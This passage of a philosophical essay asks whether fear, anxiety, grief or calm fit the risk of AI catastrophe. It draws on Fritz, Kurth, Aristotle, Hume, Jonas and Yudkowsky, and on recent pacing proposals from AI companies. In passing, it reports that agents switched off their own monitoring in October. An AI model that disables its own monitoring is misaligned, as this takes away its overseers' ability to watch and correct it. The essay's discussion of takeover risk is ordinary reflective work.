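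Many people will find that hard to accept, since the official and the neighbor know the same things. It is also easy to confuse with the less controversial point that fear of extinction fits partly because of how terrible extinction would be for both of them. Only taking the official's decision into account would be encroachment, because that decision has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

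Coordination has a more useful consequence for people who are both worried and angry. A man who can't choose between 0.4% and 20% may be warranted in worrying about AI, but his uncertainty doesn't also warrant anger at the companies for endangering everyone. To be warranted in that anger, he would need a justified belief that the companies have done something wrong. He might have one if he is justified in believing that it is wrong to impose even a 0.4% chance of extinction on people without asking them.

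### Worry that nothing relieves

Disagreement about AI has lasted partly because so little evidence can settle it. Garfinkel (2022), whose own low estimate appeared among the reviews of Carlsmith's report, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that this lack of evidence is enough to keep worry high. People might hear about several possible threats to humanity and reasonably give each a 10% chance of being a major one. If they could study each threat properly, they would end up less worried in about nine cases out of ten. They can do much of this for climate change, using tested models and records of past temperatures. When Garfinkel wrote, they had mostly analogies and abstract arguments for AI. Worry about AI therefore stays at its starting level while worry about the other threats falls.

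He compares this to two slot machines, each with a 90% chance of being a dud. Only one has a model number, so you can call its manufacturer, and you will probably learn that it never pays out. If you do, you should be more hopeful about the unmarked machine, although you have learned nothing in its favor.

On this account, people who worry more about AI than about better-understood dangers needn't be irrational, even if they will probably look overanxious afterward. Garfinkel mentions the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which serious people shared, though little of what they feared happened. His argument also fits Carlsmith's rule about changes of mind, which allows a person to expect to become calmer.

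One commenter objected that 10% is far too high a starting point. If closer study would show that 99 in 100 such scares carry a 1% risk and that the other is certain to kill everyone, the initial credence should be about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the few most plausible threats, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybees. Another commenter thought 10% was too low, because building machines more powerful than people seems dangerous even before anyone works out the details.

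If Garfinkel is right, decades of worry among some experts are only weak evidence that AI is dangerous, since they might have worried just as long about a harmless technology that was equally hard to study. That isn't a reason for calm either, because a 10% chance that nobody has been able to rule out is still a 10% chance. But AI may now be easier to study. The concerned forecasters of 2023 said they would worry less if evaluators had still not found dangerous abilities such as self-copying by 2030. So far, there is little such reassuring evidence from the agents of 2026.

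## Fear when nothing can be done or doom seems certain

People who worry about AI often hear that there is no point in worrying about something they can't change. Fritz tests this with an example. Someone you love has just had a dangerous operation and is now either healthy or irreparably harmed, with equal odds. Nobody can now change the result, and you can't learn it for the next five minutes.

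Fritz calls the case High-Stakes Surgery and thinks anxiety plainly fits it, which is hard to deny. A kind nurse might say worrying won't help, but she wouldn't say you have nothing to worry about. Whether useless anxiety is bad for you is a separate question. Most people are in a similar position with AI, except that they may have to wait for decades. Yet some philosophers think that whether a fear fits depends partly on what the person can do about the threat.

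### Reason to look further

On Kurth's account, anxiety fits only if a person has reason to look further into the threat and to reduce her exposure to it. In High-Stakes Surgery, for five minutes there is nothing to look into and no exposure to reduce, so the account implies that the anxiety doesn't fit. Fritz suspects that cases like this count against the condition.

Kurth could answer that you do have reason to find out how the patient is, even though all you can do is wait. But if that is enough, the condition holds for every uncertain harm that matters to anyone and adds nothing to the requirement of problematic uncertainty. Another answer is that there is usually something to prepare for. Psyche's *When we fear the past we’re actually still looking ahead* argues that even fear about a past event is oriented toward the future. While you wait, you could work out who will look after the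 patient's children. But it would be strange if your anxiety stopped being fitting once you had arranged that.

Fritz also has a more general objection to the idea that only productive anxiety fits. The fact that anxiety would help someone decide what to do looks like the wrong kind of reason, much like a bribe for feeling anxious. He allows that practical relevance might affect fit in some other way, but thinks defenders of the idea must explain how.

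### Danger and control

One possible explanation is that control is part of what fear is about. De Vignemont (2024), in *Fear beyond danger*, begins with people who face danger without fear. A snake handler who picks up a cobra knows that it could kill her, or she wouldn't hold it so carefully, but she may feel no fear. De Vignemont concludes that fear involves more than awareness of danger. On this view, fear's formal object is the *unsafe*, which covers both how dangerous a situation is and how well one can handle it. RISC's *Fear beyond danger* (2023), the summary of an earlier talk, defines danger as how likely one is to be harmed if one doesn't react appropriately. A frightened person takes something to be dangerous in this sense and doesn't feel able to neutralize it fully.

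On a strict reading of Kurth's condition, your anxiety in the hospital doesn't fit, because you can't do anything. But on de Vignemont's view, having no control gives you more to fear, other things being equal.

Someone who thinks of danger as just the probability of harm can also explain the snake handler's case, since her skill makes a bite unlikely. The two views differ when control doesn't affect the odds. A driver and her passenger may be equally likely to die in a crash, but only the driver controls the car. They should be equally afraid for themselves if only the odds matter, but the passenger has more to fear if control matters in its own right. Passengers do often feel more afraid, but it also seems natural to reassure a nervous passenger by telling him that he is in no more danger than the driver. De Vignemont could reply that this doesn't address his complaint, which is that he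 can't control the car.

People who apply the control view to AI need to know what their probability already includes. Suppose a woman thinks there would be a 40% chance of catastrophe if nobody took precautions, and a 75% chance that precautions will prevent it. Her overall estimate is 10%. If she then tells herself she should be less afraid than 10% warrants because engineers are working on precautions, she is counting their work twice.

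### A citizen without influence

A librarian in Lisbon might have no connection to any AI company, and she can't vote in the countries where the leading ones are based. She can read more about the danger, but she can't reduce her exposure to human extinction by moving house. Under the strict version of Kurth's condition, her anxiety wouldn't fit, while a company director's might. The strict version can't be right if the same event would kill them both.

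Kurth's later work suggests a better answer. In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) distinguish *practical anxiety*, which is unease about a new or difficult choice, from *existential anxiety*, which people feel when they consider how enormous a threat is. They quote someone who badly wants children but doubts that it would be kind or safe to have them on a warming planet. That person can't stop climate change but can decide whether to have children. The librarian has decisions to make too, such as whether to retrain or have a child. Practical anxiety can fit those decisions even if she feels existential anxiety about extinction itself, and Kurth and Pihkala allow that a person may feel both. If Kurth's condition covers only practical anxiety, High-Stakes Surgery is no objection to it.

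One of Kurth's historical examples shows how small the decision can be. In the eighteenth century, John Woolman's employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman was a hired clerk and couldn't have abolished slavery, but he felt uneasy about his part in it. He wrote the bill, then told both his employer and the buyer that he thought slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. An office worker whose manager asks her to hand a task to an AI system she distrusts might feel a milder unease.

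If the control view counts only a person's own control, the librarian has more to fear than the director. But a patient under anesthetic would then be about as unsafe as anyone can be, however good the surgeon. The view makes more sense if it also counts other people's control when they are able and willing to use it for the person's benefit. A hijacker's complete control of a plane doesn't make the passengers safer. Similarly, a company's ability to switch off a system makes the librarian safer only if the company would use it, even when that would cost a lot of money.

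Political control raises the same problem on a larger scale. Voters could in principle elect governments that would halt the most dangerous projects. But people in a burning theater could also all get out if nobody pushed, and that doesn't help much once people start pushing. An ability that people have only as a group is of little use unless they can coordinate. The librarian's own share of it is tiny. Fritz imagines watching a hostage crisis on television and notes that, with enough effort, he might just possibly think of the right words to end it peacefully. He thinks such a slim chance of being useful doesn't make anxiety prudent, and it would be just as odd to call that chance control. A letter to a legislator has a better chance of helping, but not enough to make her safe.

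So shared and political control should count according to how likely people are to use it in time. A good estimate of the probability of catastrophe would already include that likelihood, so the control view is less distinctive than it first appears.

### Six weeks and three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced two measures to control AI development. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

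The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. For someone who spreads a 20% chance of catastrophe evenly over twenty years, three fewer days of exposure lower that chance by about one in 12,000, which is far too little to change how afraid she should be. The delay could matter more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix something that would have gone wrong, but the length of the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic will.

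The delay is better evidence about whether a leading company would stop at all. People who expect commercial competition to make any pause impossible should now be a little less sure. But a pause under light pressure doesn't show that a company would stop when the pressure is much greater. Anthropic chose the timing and can change its mind, and the librarian has no say in either. The agents that switched off their own monitoring in October are also a reason for less confidence that AI can be controlled.

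The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. An agreement would address a weakness of Anthropic's delay, which is that other companies can carry on. But this is only a proposal, so people can't yet rely on it to stop anything.

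The developers would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If he is right, a dangerous system might stay under the limit, and a person who felt safe because the limit existed would be misjudging the danger.

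### Some hope of escape

Aristotle argues in the *Rhetoric* (II.5) that people feel fear only while they have some hope of escape. This conflicts with the idea that fear grows as control shrinks, which implies that a person who is certain to die and can do nothing about it should have the most to fear. Aristotle says that those who think they have already suffered every horror, such as people in the middle of being executed, grow cold toward the future. As a sign of this, he notes that fear makes people deliberate and, in the translation Bobier quotes in *Emotion in Action*, "no one deliberates concerning things that are not hoped for". Bobier's example is someone working out how to get to work on time, who must have some hope of managing it.

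In *Aristotle's Understanding of Fear's Expression*, Leighton also holds that, for Aristotle, hope and deliberation connect fear with action. But in High-Stakes Surgery, you can hope that the patient is well without hoping to find anything useful to do. Aristotle's view allows for your anxiety in the hospital if fear requires only the first kind of hope, but it has the same problem as Kurth's condition if fear requires the second. The argument from deliberation supports requiring the second, which is a reason to treat that argument as a point about what fear usually leads to.

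Hume explains fear without mentioning escape. In *Of the direct passions*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he says that an event that would cause grief if it were certain causes fear when it is only probable. The imagination switches quickly between picturing the event and picturing its absence, but feelings fade slowly, like the sound of a plucked string. Grief from one picture is still there when joy arrives from the other, and the mixture is fear if grief predominates and hope if joy does. Hume thinks these passions are strongest at even odds. As the bad outcome becomes more likely, the joy fades and fear gradually turns into pure grief. People's stress in the guessing game with the snakes also peaked near even odds, but the experiment doesn't show that they were grieving when the bad outcome was 90% likely.

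Hume can easily account for High-Stakes Surgery, because he says it makes no difference whether an event is uncertain in itself or already settled but unknown to us. He gives a similar case of a man who has left a sick friend and feels more anxious than he would at the bedside, though even there he could neither help the friend nor judge the illness. If he were present, he would know many small details that he now has to imagine.

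Hume is less clear about when grief replaces fear. In the *Treatise* he writes that an evil causes grief when it is "certain or probable", which leaves little room for fear once the evil is more likely than not. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions* he writes "certain or very probable", which better fits the gradual change he describes.

### The prisoner and the rack

Hume also discusses a man in a well-guarded prison, with no means of escape, who trembles at the thought of the rack to which a court has sentenced him. The prisoner seems to feel fear without uncertainty or hope. Hume says that the man's mind keeps recoiling from the thought and being driven back to it, and that this movement produces a feeling very much like fear. This account leaves open whether the prisoner's fear fits his situation, because it explains only what causes the feeling. It also covers someone who trembles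 at the edge of a precipice while knowing that he is perfectly secure, and that fear doesn't fit.

Blatter thinks dread, terror or despair would fit the prisoner's case better than fear, while on the control view the prisoner's fear fits as well as any could. The control view seems closer to what most people would say, since it would be bizarre to tell a man on his way to the rack that he had nothing to be afraid of. But Blatter concedes that his claim about the prisoner is the more controversial part of his account, and he thinks of dread and terror as similar to fear with an element of despair, so much of the disagreement may be about a word. Whatever we call the prisoner's feeling, it shouldn't become milder because a jailer tells him that his last chance of a reprieve has gone, since the rack will hurt just as much. He may in fact become calmer, though, as Aristotle expected.

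It does make sense for the fear to prompt different actions once nothing can be done. The prisoner has reason to keep asking about a reprieve while one is possible, but once it is impossible, he might do better to write to his family.

### Death with dignity

Few people have described near-certainty of an AI catastrophe as fully as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. On April 1, 2022, he published an essay announcing "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the essay's title and one of its answers were April Fools' jokes. In the essay, Yudkowsky rounds humanity's chance of survival to 0% and says that double that chance would still round to 0%.

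Since people find it hard to work for that, Yudkowsky suggested aiming for dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, whether the chance of survival rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 50% to 67%. The first is a gain of 0.0001 percentage points and the second a gain of 17, but on this scale a researcher can accomplish as much in a nearly hopeless world as in a promising one.

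Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. He gives a strategic reason for this, although it may look like an example of Hume's theory. A small gain in log-odds raises the probability of survival, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p), the same formula that predicted stress in the snake game. The gain therefore raises p about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Anxiety that peaked at even odds would push people hardest when effort of this kind did the most good, which would make it useful but not necessarily fitting.

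Whether a person who shares this outlook should feel fear, grief or despair depends on how close to certain she is and on what she is thinking about. If she puts the chance of survival at 1%, that is ten times the chance of losing in Fritz's Terrible Lottery, which was enough to make anxiety fit. Fear can therefore still fit, and so can hope. Vazard (2023), in *Is Hope More Like Faith or More Like Worry?*, treats hope as an emotion through which people see a good outcome as possible but uncertain. If her evidence leaves the catastrophe uncertain, it must leave survival uncertain too.

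If survival seems as far-fetched to her as Bigfoot finding a cure for cancer, the Suspension Threshold rules out both worry about doom and hope of avoiding it. She is like the baseball fan who has confirmed the result, except that her news is bad. Some grief would fit, because she has lost the old age and grandchildren she was counting on. People grieve in much the same way for a dying parent before the death. But she may not know when or how the end will come. Hume imagines a father who learns from someone he trusts that one of his sons has died, but not which one. His feelings can't settle into pure grief until he finds out, even though every possibility is terrible. She could remain in the same state for years.

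Such grief also has to rest on good evidence. Forecasters disagree enough that near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify, and a woman whose son is missing has reason to be terrified long before she has reason to grieve. *Success without dignity* raises this sort of objection, arguing that humanity isn't stuck at the bottom of Yudkowsky's curve, that every improvement helps, and that luck might be enough. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed, and mostly objects that the talk of dignity is depressing and demotivating. Thinking about "outs", the cards that could still win a losing hand, may well help people work, but it doesn't make grief any less fitting.

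Despair is harder to justify than grief. If despair includes the thought that nothing is worth trying, it doesn't fit a world where effort still improves the odds, even slightly. Yudkowsky argues against that thought in his essay. He tells readers not to count on survival, but to stay in a position to use any unexpected good fortune. He also rejects assuming that some unlikely plan will work on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He expects people who do this to make one comfortable assumption after another until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist.

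In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast host asked Yudkowsky about a line from someone at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." If Aristotle is right that deliberating needs hope, nobody can fight without hoping for something, because fighting involves deliberating. But people can give up hope of one thing and fight for another. The essay replaces survival with a goal that its readers can expect to make progress on, so they have something to deliberate about. The speaker may also have kept more hope than the line suggests.

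MIRI's next steps support that. In 2023, Yudkowsky publicly called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He later said in an interview that he had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the idea had no popular support, and that it would lack dignity not even to say what should be done. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications were likely to become a higher priority than research. The title of the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. A reader could be 99% sure of that conditional and still think there is a 30% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it. She would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 69%, and neither Aristotle nor Hume would expect her to have stopped being afraid.

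## Hans Jonas's duty to fear: is calm a mistake?

A reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 69% has good reason to be afraid. Suppose she finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees with it and still sleeps soundly. Her calm isn't necessarily a mistake, even though fear would fit the danger. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, thought that calm about the distant future could be a failure of duty.

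Jonas made this claim in a book that came out in German in 1979 and in English, as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984. By his own account, members of every party invoked him in the West German parliament. *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay on the same theme, argues that modern technology has given people powers for which traditional ethics has no precedent. Earlier moralists could concentrate on how people treat their neighbors, because nobody could do much to those who would live a thousand years later. Jonas therefore proposed a new rule, that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

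Jonas was thinking mainly of pollution and exhausted resources, which he considered harder to prevent than nuclear war. But his rule also covers both kinds of AI catastrophe, since extinction would end human life and a permanent loss of control might make it no longer genuine.

### Learning from fear

Jonas thought that fear works well enough for dangers close to home. People who smell gas in the kitchen become afraid without being taught to. But they feel little for those who will live centuries from now. As Ferguson explains in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025), Jonas didn't think reasoning alone could make up for this. Someone might accept a proof that she owes something to future generations and still do nothing, because in his view a duty doesn't motivate people without feeling.

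Jonas calls his remedy the *heuristics of fear*. "Heuristic" comes from a Greek word for discovering, and the idea is that people discover what they value by imagining its loss. Suppose a woman imagines a world in which AI systems make every important decision, kindly and well. Nobody is hungry, but she finds the picture horrible. She has learned that she wants people to run their own affairs, a value she might never have listed before. Jonas thinks people recognize evils more easily than goods and disagree less about evils.

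This is a sensible way to find out what would count as a catastrophe, but it can't show whether one is coming, because a vivid picture can frighten people whatever the odds. Jonas calls fear a "first word" rather than the last, and says that what people fear most isn't always what most deserves to be feared.

Jonas also says that if the fear doesn't come by itself, people have a duty to seek it out "by an effort of reason and imagination".

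### People who don't exist yet

Fear for future generations can arguably fit, even though those people don't exist yet. Fear needs a possible harm to something the person values. A couple who plan to have a child can already fear that the child will inherit a disease. Similarly, someone can fear that people born in 2150 will live at the mercy of machines. Jonas describes this sort of fear as pity felt in advance.

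Extinction is a harder case. If AI killed everyone in 2050, nobody would be alive in 2150 to suffer, so a fear for the people of 2150 would be about no one. Jonas's rule suggests that the fear could be for humanity's survival instead, just as people can fear that a language will die out without fearing for anyone who would have spoken it.

That fear fits only if humanity's survival is worth valuing, which philosophers dispute. An old man with no children might say he doesn't care what happens after his death, and Jonas would answer that he ought to. If Jonas is right, the man's calm comes from a moral failing, and correcting his estimate of the danger wouldn't make him afraid.

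### What kind of "ought"

In 2019 the climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I want you to panic." She could have meant that fear fits climate change, that frightened people act faster, or that decent people would be frightened. Ferguson thinks she was also demanding that her listeners be afraid, and finds the same demand in Jonas.

Jonas also makes all three milder claims, but none of them amounts to his demand that we deliberately make ourselves afraid. Fear can fit a danger without anyone being obliged to feel it. If fear is merely useful, people could replace it with anything that worked as well. And a good person may be prone to fear in the right circumstances without working herself up into it.

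Ferguson interprets Jonas's duty to fear as a duty to imagine the danger in a way that invites fear. This answers the objection that people can't feel fear at will, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Ferguson draws on Aristotle, who defines fear in the *Rhetoric* as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil, and says in *De Anima* that imagination, unlike perception, is at least partly up to us. For example, a driver who once nearly hit a cyclist at an intersection can choose to recall it whenever she approaches, even though she can't make herself feel afraid. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard, and Jonas in effect tells citizens to do this to themselves.

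This makes the duty possible to carry out, but it also changes it. Suppose the calm reader spends an evening picturing an AI takeover as honestly as she can and still feels nothing. On Ferguson's interpretation, she has done what Jonas asked, but we still don't know whether her calm is a mistake.

Ferguson adds that such demands put pressure on people to share a group's feelings. If a woman's colleagues tell her that they are angry about their working conditions and that she ought to be too, she has a reason to ask whether she should be. But to answer, she has to consider whether anger would fit, whether it would help and what it would show about her character, and these are the three considerations that the new "ought" was supposed to go beyond.

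Still, fit alone may not be a sufficient standard, because a person could avoid criticism by refusing to read about AI. She would then have no response to assess. Jonas's duty to imagine gives us a reason to object to her refusal. But as Ferguson points out, Jonas doesn't say who has the duty or how much fear they should seek. It would be cruel to make a seven-year-old picture the end of the world, and unfair to expect as much of a nurse on night shifts as of the head of an AI company.

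### Why no fear can be too little

*Unfitting Absent Emotion* (Fritz, 2023) argues that calm can be a mistake, and its argument doesn't rely on any special duty to fear. If a twinge of fear is too little, as with the news of ecological disaster, then feeling no fear is also too little. Fritz's example is a news report that a hurricane is about to destroy his hometown and will probably kill many of his closest friends and relatives.

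Fritz compares the strength of an emotion with confidence in a claim. Suppose the evidence supports being 80% confident that it will rain. A confidence of 50% is too low, 10% is worse, and 1% is worse still, so it would be bizarre to say that 0% is fine.

Fritz admits that the argument has severe consequences. Someone driving with the radio on may hear about an unjust law, pass a dead animal and notice the lovely weather, all within a few seconds. Few people would respond with all three of indignation, disgust and delight. Fritz concludes that most people constantly lack emotions that it is unfitting to lack, though often they aren't to blame.

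It is tempting to look for an exception for people who have a lot on their minds. A man with a sick father and a rent increase may say that he can't worry about AI as well. Fritz considers three ways to turn this into a claim about fit:

- Perhaps less important matters become clutter, and responding to them is a mistake. But then someone who grieves for a relative and also manages to smile at a joke would be going wrong, and if she heard two jokes, neither could be funnier than the other.
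- Perhaps the standard relaxes whenever there is a lot to respond to. But a music lover who is unmoved by a colleague's illness and by the bullying of his own child can't use them to explain why a beautiful song hardly moves him either.
- Perhaps the standard relaxes only when other emotions have used up a person's energy. But then how much one danger merits would depend on whether the person happened to be upset about something else, and Fritz finds no good explanation of why it should.

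So the man with the sick father has a very good excuse for not fearing AI, but his troubles don't make AI any less fearsome.

### When a shrug is enough

Fritz takes a milder view elsewhere, which limits this conclusion. It doesn't require people to be upset by a trivial loss, enjoy a fairly beautiful cupboard door at a yard sale, or worry about mildly worrying news from the stock market. But something has gone wrong if Martin Shkreli, who charged extortionate prices for a life-saving medicine, feels no shame.

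Fritz explains the difference by the range of strengths at which an emotion fits. Fit works like a permission when the range includes zero, because apathy then fits as well as the emotion does, and like a demand when the range stops above zero. Fritz denies that a little pleasure must always match the beautiful cupboard door better than none. Although the pleasure registers the door's beauty, Fritz argues that leaving something out isn't the same as getting it wrong, just as the bottom half of a photograph shows less than the whole but is no less accurate.

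Whether it is a mistake to be calm about AI therefore depends on how large the danger is on a person's evidence. On the illustrative square-root scale, Thorstad's figure of one in five million merits a fear of about 0.04 out of 100, so anyone whose evidence supports it may stay calm. The median superforecaster's 0.38% merits about 6. That is nearly as much as the toy that might blind a child merits, and Fritz thinks it would be a mistake to watch that calmly.

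The scale is too rough to show exactly where the permission ends, and some people will disagree with Fritz about the toy. But if he is right, many forecasters who count as skeptics shouldn't be completely calm when they give the danger their full attention.

### In praise of fearlessness

In *Be Not Afraid*, Paytas (2021) sides with the Stoics, who thought people were better off without fear. Most philosophers who write about virtue admire courage, which they understand as facing danger despite fear. Paytas thinks it is better to have no fear to overcome. He imagines a soldier alone behind enemy lines. Her body is in a state of alarm, and she knows she could turn back and claim she was ambushed, but she has no urge to. She isn't courageous if courage requires fear, yet she seems at least as admirable as someone who has to fight the urge to run.

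Paytas objects to a particular kind of fear. Suppose the former boxing champion Lennox Lewis leaves a pub because a younger, larger man wants to fight him. For Paytas, Lewis is afraid if he would still want to leave after deciding that he ought to fight. If that decision would end his wish to leave at once, he is showing only *value-driven avoidance*, meaning caution that follows his judgment. Paytas objects to the fear because it makes people less reliable, sets their motives against their judgment and shows that they care too much about their own safety.

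Paytas doesn't deny that such fear can fit the danger. He compares it to envy. If a colleague gets a promotion I wanted, my envy may fit the situation, but a better person would be happy for her. So Paytas's argument doesn't contradict Fritz's, because a calm person could lack a fitting fear and still be admirable.

The argument also covers only some fear of AI. A woman who takes a job testing dangerous models and has no urge to escape it counts as fearless, even if worry keeps her awake. Paytas also sets aside fear for other people, because it doesn't come with any particular urge. Someone afraid for a boxer might want to get him out of the ring, or might tell him that he has to face his opponent. Jonas's fear is for other people, so someone could accept everything Paytas says and still do as Jonas asks.

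Value-driven avoidance shows that people can take a danger seriously without fear. An engineer may insist on another month of tests simply because she judges them necessary. If she gives the danger all the attention it needs and changes her plans for it, it's hard to see what fear would add. Ferguson raises a related objection, that Jonas may underestimate how well people respond to reasons without emotion. Jonas's view that only feeling can move the will is a psychological claim, and he offers no experiments to support it.

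But the hurricane example suggests that acting well isn't enough. Suppose the man who stays calm at the news calls his family, arranges cars and books hotel rooms, all of which is admirable. If he then sits in front of the television with nothing left to do and still feels nothing, his response seems to lack something, even though his fear would make no one safer. His actions are good evidence that he cares, but they don't show that his calm fits the danger.

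### Fears on the other side

Jonas wanted people to give prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss. Scholars generally credit him with laying the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes a well-known version of the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

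But people can also describe a lost benefit as a doom. A man with a fatal nerve disease may be terrified that governments will slow AI down and delay the cure until it is too late for him. If everyone has a duty to imagine the worst, he can ask others to picture the children who will die of diseases that AI could have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million more deaths. That isn't far short of the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction, counting only people now alive.

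Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks. Slow approval of new medicines, for example, protects people from side effects but leaves the sick untreated. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only when people overlook some of the risks.

This is a serious objection to a rule about action, because nobody can both build a system and not build it, but it is less serious for a duty to fear. A sailor adrift in a leaking boat can fear both thirst and drowning, and both fears can fit his situation. So the sick man's fear gives other people no reason to give up theirs. But Jonas wanted fear to guide action, and opposite fears can't do that until someone weighs them against each other.

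The precautionary principle can also give opposite advice about the same technology, depending on whether decisions are judged singly or together. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh notes that each decision to develop or deploy a slightly better system adds very little risk. Suppose there are a thousand such decisions, and each independently adds a 0.005% chance of extinction. The principle would probably require going ahead with each system considered alone, because it brings benefits in medicine or public services for hardly any risk. But the thousand decisions together carry about a 5% chance of extinction, so the principle would probably recommend caution about the series. Similarly, it might be fitting to stay calm about each new model but a mistake to stay calm about all of them together.

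Jonas's best reply to the objection from opposite fears is that the losses differ in kind. According to Young's summary in *Hans Jonas*, Jonas's first principle is that people must never put the existence of human life at stake. A late cure is a terrible loss for those who needed it, but humanity can survive the delay and still find the cure, while it can't recover from extinction. TheCollector reports that, for Jonas, the promise of a better life can't justify "total stakes", and that people who take such risks act more from arrogance than from necessity. Sunstein partly agrees, since he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

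AI may be a case of this kind. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty, terms that usually refer to known and unknown odds. He is commenting on a model with four ways for humanity to survive, any one of which would be enough. Someone with no idea whether each would work might treat them as four coin tosses, which gives a 1 in 16 chance of doom, or about 6%. Grossi argues that doom is more likely under such ignorance than one might first think, because of how the four are related.

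Jonas's principle still needs a threshold. Nearly any new technology has some tiny chance of ending humanity, so banning every technology with such a chance would ban nearly all of them. It is also unclear how the principle applies when both building a technology and not building it could end humanity. If AI could prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, people could build it out of necessity rather than arrogance.

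Someone might also fear that a government strong enough to stop AI everywhere would become a permanent tyranny, under which human life was no longer genuine. Jonas can't easily dismiss this fear. He wrote that survival might require a temporary loss of freedom, and thought that a well-informed tyranny might handle the crisis better than a capitalist democracy. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these remarks were meant to frighten readers into changing while they still had a choice. But if so, Jonas was also asking his readers to fear tyranny. Someone who fears both AI and tyranny can't use Jonas's principle alone to decide which fear to act on, and has to estimate how likely each danger is.

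Jonas expected people to mock the alarmists if the disaster never came. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he answers, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He is right that a good outcome wouldn't show that the fear failed to fit the danger, since the warnings may have prevented the disaster. But people who warn against slowing AI down could say the same of their own warnings if AI goes ahead and all is well.

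## Fear that fits and fear that helps

Jonas wanted people to work at being afraid. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a university student's 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what happened when fear came without any effort. It responds to Carlsmith's essay, which mentioned only briefly that bringing gut feelings into line with one's estimates can harm mental health.

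About six months earlier, the student had "realised" at a gut level that they would die, probably well before they wanted to. Over the same period, their feelings also came to match their considered views about advanced AI and its existential risk. The harms they list include depression, a dramatic drop in motivation to work, less clear thinking, and a shift from helping others toward self-preservation. They also put off exams, expected a somewhat lower degree result, and failed to run a university effective altruism group well. The benefits were that they examined their beliefs about AI much more closely and became more interested in some philosophical questions. Overall, the student thought the change had substantially reduced both their satisfaction with life and the good they did, counting everyone impartially.

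The post can't show how much of this came from fear of AI, because fear of death began at the same time and the student had a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder with rumination, as well as other difficulties. The student points this out and gives another reason other people might fare better. The student had always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, so feeling them could add little.

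It is less clear whether the fear improved the student's judgment. In one comment under the post, the student says the fear led to somewhat better views on AI safety, and in another reports being worse overall at forming true beliefs. Both could be true of someone who thinks harder about one subject while depressed about everything. But the student never says the estimate of the danger was wrong, and told a commenter that the advice was only that some people shouldn't try to feel their beliefs, not that they should change them.

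### Why nobody should feel all of it

Fritz argues that fitting anxiety and prudent anxiety conflict almost everywhere, for almost everyone. Bad and unsettled possibilities are so common that anyone who felt all the anxiety that fits them would have a terrible life. Anxiety is unpleasant, and philosophers with different views of what makes a life go well mostly agree that unpleasant feelings make it worse. So anyone who thinks we would be better off feeling all this anxiety has to identify benefits that outweigh the unpleasantness.

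Anxiety has benefits. It makes people look for information, as when a man who thinks he left the stove on goes back to check. It also makes them cautious, which can help even if they can't prevent what they are anxious about. An investor can't stop the stock market from collapsing, but she can spread her money across different kinds of investments.

These benefits disappear when there is nothing to find out or decide, as in High-Stakes Surgery. Fritz thinks useless anxiety is much more common than the useful kind.

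Perhaps feeling accurately is good for a person in itself, in the way that knowing the truth may be. Fritz grants this for the sake of argument and imagines someone who has just finished a book about historical atrocities. She feels sad, but she knows a way to distract herself that will end the sadness sooner than fits. She won't forget what she read, and the distraction will cause her no trouble later. Fritz thinks she would be better off distracting herself. Her beliefs will still be accurate, and if accurate feeling is good for her, she can get more of it by enjoying something that really is enjoyable. (He allows that a person who always escaped from unpleasant feelings might be missing something important.)

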